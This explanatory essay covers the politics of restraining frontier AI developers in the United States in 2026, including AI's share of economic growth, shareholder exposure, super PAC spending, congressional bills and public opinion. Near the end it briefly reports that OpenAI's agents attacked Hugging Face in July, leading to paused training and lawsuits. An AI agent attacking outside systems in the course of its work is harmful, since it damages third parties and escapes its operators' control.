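The developers have so far disagreed about AI regulation. OpenAI's president and Anthropic have funded opposing campaigns, which is hard to explain if the industry has a single interest. Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation for their own benefit fits better where the developers' interests coincide, as when OpenAI and Anthropic both warned policymakers about open-weight models that compete with their own.

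### How much American growth comes from AI?

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026 (Brown, *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, 2026). Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, estimates that AI-related investment added about 1.3 percentage points to recent growth (EconoTimes, *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth*, 2026). If that estimate holds for the third quarter, AI-related investment accounted for about 30% of the quarter's growth.

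Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США* reports what looks like the opposite result. Analysts at the firm Euler estimated that imports of AI equipment took about 1.5 points off growth in the same quarter. Gross domestic product measures what a country produces, so statisticians add a $100 imported chip to investment and then subtract $100 as an import. The chip's net contribution is zero, which is why the estimate doesn't mean that foreign chips made Americans poorer. If Slok's estimate leaves imports out, the two estimates roughly cancel, and AI investment directly added almost nothing to American output.

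The indirect effect, through share prices and consumer spending, may be larger. The first official estimate of growth for the quarter was lower, at 3.4%. In that estimate, investment in information-processing equipment grew at a rate of 37.4% and consumer spending at 3.8% (Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*). But consumer spending makes up about two-thirds of the economy, so it contributed much more to growth. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* argues that wages cannot explain this spending, because total wages rose only 0.6% in a year after inflation, and that well-off households are probably spending more because their shares have gained value. If so, a government that caused share prices to fall could damage growth more than one that only reduced orders for chips.

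Some of the loss would be temporary. According to The National Memo, builders in parts of the country can't find enough workers, and investment in structures other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. If AI companies built less, other businesses could hire the construction workers they no longer needed and buy computers more cheaply. But this could take years, and a president facing an election might not want to wait.

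Taxes create a weaker dependence, at least in Washington. California's budget benefits visibly from AI investment, but federal law lets companies deduct the full cost of much of their equipment in the year they buy it. A company that spends heavily on chips can therefore cut its current federal tax bill. Democratic leaders on the tax-writing committees want to reduce that deduction and are considering new taxes on AI and data centres, according to National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?*

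### What savers would lose

At the end of 2025, seven technology companies, most of them heavily involved in AI, made up about a third of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many retirement funds copy. A saver with $100,000 in such a fund had about $33,000 in those seven. If a ban on frontier training cut their value by 30%, the saver would lose about $10,000, even if no other stock fell.

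Once a developer's shares are publicly traded, the losses from restraining it fall on more people. While Anthropic was private, those losses would have fallen mainly on its staff, suppliers, investment firms and state funds. Now anyone can buy its shares, and index funds have to buy them if their index adds the company. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, about 58% of American families owned shares, directly or through funds. The richest 10% of households own nearly 90% of the shares that households hold, so most families would lose little money, but millions of voters would see their retirement accounts fall.

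Share ownership could also increase public pressure for safety, if Zhang is right that investors will demand it. In The Korea Times she suggests that this pressure has been weak partly because safety failures have had no direct financial consequences for most people. Her argument is strongest for people who own shares in many companies. If a developer caused an accident that damaged the whole economy, a founder could lose their own fortune, but a pension fund would lose money on nearly every company it owned. Savers might therefore support audits and security rules but strongly oppose a ban, which would lower share prices at once to prevent an accident that may never happen.

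The White House can react quickly when an important AI company is in trouble, as it did with Nvidia in November 2026. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence. Within days, the company lost roughly $1 trillion in market value, almost as much as Anthropic was worth at its offering price. President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed the board to take Huang back, and it did so eleven days after he resigned, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Lindblom and Block would expect this intervention, but the close relationship Huang had cultivated with Trump could also explain it. Five senators have asked why Trump intervened, and his reason remains in dispute.

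### What agencies would lose

The Pentagon's break with Anthropic is the best test of how much the government needs any one developer. Roytburg reports that the department said it had moved most of its AI work to other models within months and would no longer be "single-threaded to one AI provider". An agency can evidently replace one supplier if another sells something similar.

The government can't do that if it restrains every developer at once. But under a ban on training, the armed forces would keep the models they already use and lose only future improvements. How much that loss matters depends on whether rival states keep improving their models. Block's wartime exception probably doesn't make the government less dependent on the companies here. The United States is fighting Iran, and a government at war may worry less about business confidence, but its generals will want better AI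 even more.

### Can a developer become too important to fail?

If officials fear losing the developers, the developers have a reason to encourage that fear. Leicht argues in *How To Grow Too Big To Fail* that OpenAI gains from seeming "too big to fail" even if it never needs a rescue. The impression makes it harder for politicians to stop helping with permits, electricity and copyright. It also reassures investors and foreign governments considering a deal.

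Leicht traces the impression to three things. AI has driven the stock market up, and no president wants to preside over a crash. OpenAI has signed so many contracts that chip makers, builders, large companies and foreign governments would suffer if it collapsed, and they might lobby on its behalf. AI is becoming a basic input for the economy and the armed forces. Leicht accepts that America needs AI but doubts it needs OpenAI in particular. He admits the two are hard to separate, because OpenAI's failure could bring down much of the industry.

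The strategy went wrong in late 2025, when OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government might provide a "backstop" for the company's financing. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out a bailout, and Sam Altman disowned the idea. Critics then treated even unrelated proposals, such as extending a tax credit for chip factories to more of the AI supply chain, as attempts to get public money. Leicht supports government help for AI as a whole but warns that a developer that seems to want special treatment makes that help harder to defend.

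He also gives reasons to think a rescue is unlikely. Governments save companies for their jobs or their strategic value, as the United States did with the aircraft maker Lockheed in 1971 and its carmakers in 2008 and 2009. OpenAI has few employees, and most of them are in California, which hardly affects presidential elections. If it failed because AI had disappointed investors, its strategic value would look smaller. And other companies could take over most of its chips, data centres and staff.

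If Leicht is right that others can absorb a failed developer's assets, a government can shut down one reckless company without losing those assets, though this would do little to slow the industry. A rescue could also give the state more control than any current law does. When the US government saved General Motors in 2009, it made the chief executive resign and ended up with about 61% of the shares. A developer that asked for similar help might have to accept limits on training in return.

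### What political spending achieved

Two networks of super PACs, campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited money but can't give it to candidates, fought over AI in the elections of November 2026. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives their spending and results, and Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, describes their aims:

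| Network | Main backers | What it wants | Spending | Candidates elected to Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife | Light federal rules that override state laws | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 |
| Public First | Anthropic, Dario Amodei and others | Stronger safeguards | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 |

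Leading the Future's 85% success rate means little, because it mostly backed candidates who were going to win anyway. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) found from election filings a few days before the vote that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, and much more had gone to primaries.

The most expensive fight was over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who ran in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent about $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. OpenAI's employees were so unhappy about the race that Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million.

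In South Carolina, groups linked to Leading the Future spent more than $4 million on the Republican Senate candidate Darline Graham, who lost in a state that Trump had won by 18 points. The network also spent over $2 million supporting Byron Donalds for governor of Florida. Donalds won and then supported state AI rules that the network's donors oppose. Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

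Olson was right that a few rich donors would organise quickly, but voters disliked the industry enough to make its support a liability in some places. Elon Musk, the largest political donor connected with a frontier developer, spent more than $445 million. He had aims well beyond AI, and he achieved little where he spent the most. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that he spent about $224 million on Republicans in Texas, where Democrats won nearly all the statewide races.

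Lobbyists may get more for their money in Congress. A law has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, so opponents need to stop or weaken it at only one stage. Leading the Future's spokesman has pointed out that AI regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate.

### What the new Congress can do

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. If all Democrats vote together, they need four Republican senators to reach 60 votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so they would need as many as 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

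The majority can hold hearings, summon executives and demand documents by itself. House Democratic committee leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Anthropic finished selling its shares about six weeks before the new Congress is due to convene, but OpenAI has put off its listing until 2027, so it may have to approach investors while its executives are testifying under oath.

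Members have proposed many bills, but few of them would limit training directly:

- Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.
- Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make developers liable if their systems cause harm by doing something that would be illegal for a person.
- Senator Maria Cantwell wants enforceable safety standards and independent audits before release.
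- Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected senator, wants a federal agency to oversee developers (NDTV Profit's *AI Giants Could Face A Regulatory Reckoning As US Democrats Take Congress*).
- Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligent AI.

Democrats disagree about licensing, liability, taxes and whether federal rules should override state ones. Some incoming committee leaders also oppose a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees.

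Limits on chip exports have a better chance of passing, because Congress can attach them to the annual defence bill, which Trump needs for his military budget. One proposal would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, and another would require location trackers on some chips. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, puts the chance that at least a couple of these measures pass as high as 65% (Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026)). The measures would slow Chinese developers while leaving American ones free to continue.

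### The president and the public disagree

Trump opposes mandatory federal limits on AI and encourages the companies to police themselves. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* reports that he regards the industry as critical for global competition and as an engine of the stock market. "You're going to have a winner, or you're going to have a loser," he told technology executives in September (quoted in McQue, 2026, *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats*). Sanders still thinks Trump may be persuadable, since "he changes his mind every day".

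Most Americans want more caution. An AP-NORC poll in September found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, and in an October survey 66% of registered voters wanted more regulation. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good, and more than half said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their vote. The Republican lobbyist Greta Joynes told Miller and colleagues that the message about beating China had failed in places where her party needed it.

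These polls don't show majority support for stopping frontier development. People who want "more regulation" may mean protection for children, jobs or privacy. Public opposition is clearest when somebody plans a data centre nearby. Voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures in November, mostly because of land, water and electricity bills rather than fear of AI escaping control. If enough towns refuse, they will make new training capacity slower and more expensive to build, even without a national policy on AI safety.

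### When could the political will arise?

The incidents of 2026 tested the prediction that a disaster would create the will to restrain AI. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, developers paused some of their training, state attorneys general opened investigations, and California sued. The president obtained a voluntary accord. By early December, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models, but several bills were circulating, some with bipartisan support, and more than two dozen House members had joined a new caucus on AI safety.

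The government moved faster over Nvidia. Within four weeks of the story about Huang on 29 October, the Commerce Department had restricted Chinese access to American chips in foreign data centres and imposed trade restrictions on Megaspeed and six other Asian companies. The Republican speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both backed adding chip limits to the defence bill. Politicians who hesitate to slow AI because China might win will restrict it quickly when they think China is benefiting, though officials may have been drafting some of these measures before the story broke.

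The July attack had a known culprit, but most people felt no harm from it. If an AI failure shut hospitals or emptied bank accounts, the government would find it much harder to respond with a voluntary accord, especially if investigators could name the developer within days.

A collapse in AI shares could also change the politics, but the direction is hard to predict. Officials would have less investment left to protect, as Block's theory predicts for a depression. But by Vogel's account, voters worried about their jobs would become more sympathetic to business, and the president might remove rules to try to revive the boom.

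Without a disaster of that kind, political support for reports, audits and tighter chip controls could lead to laws in 2027, if Trump accepts them as part of a bargain. A law that halts large training runs is unlikely before he leaves office in January 2029. It could come sooner if he changed his mind, since Republicans lost heavily in November and his opposition is the main obstacle. Phil Aroneanu, whose group Irreplaceable began a seven-figure campaign in December to halt all frontier development, expects resistance to regulation to "break dramatically" once it starts to give way.
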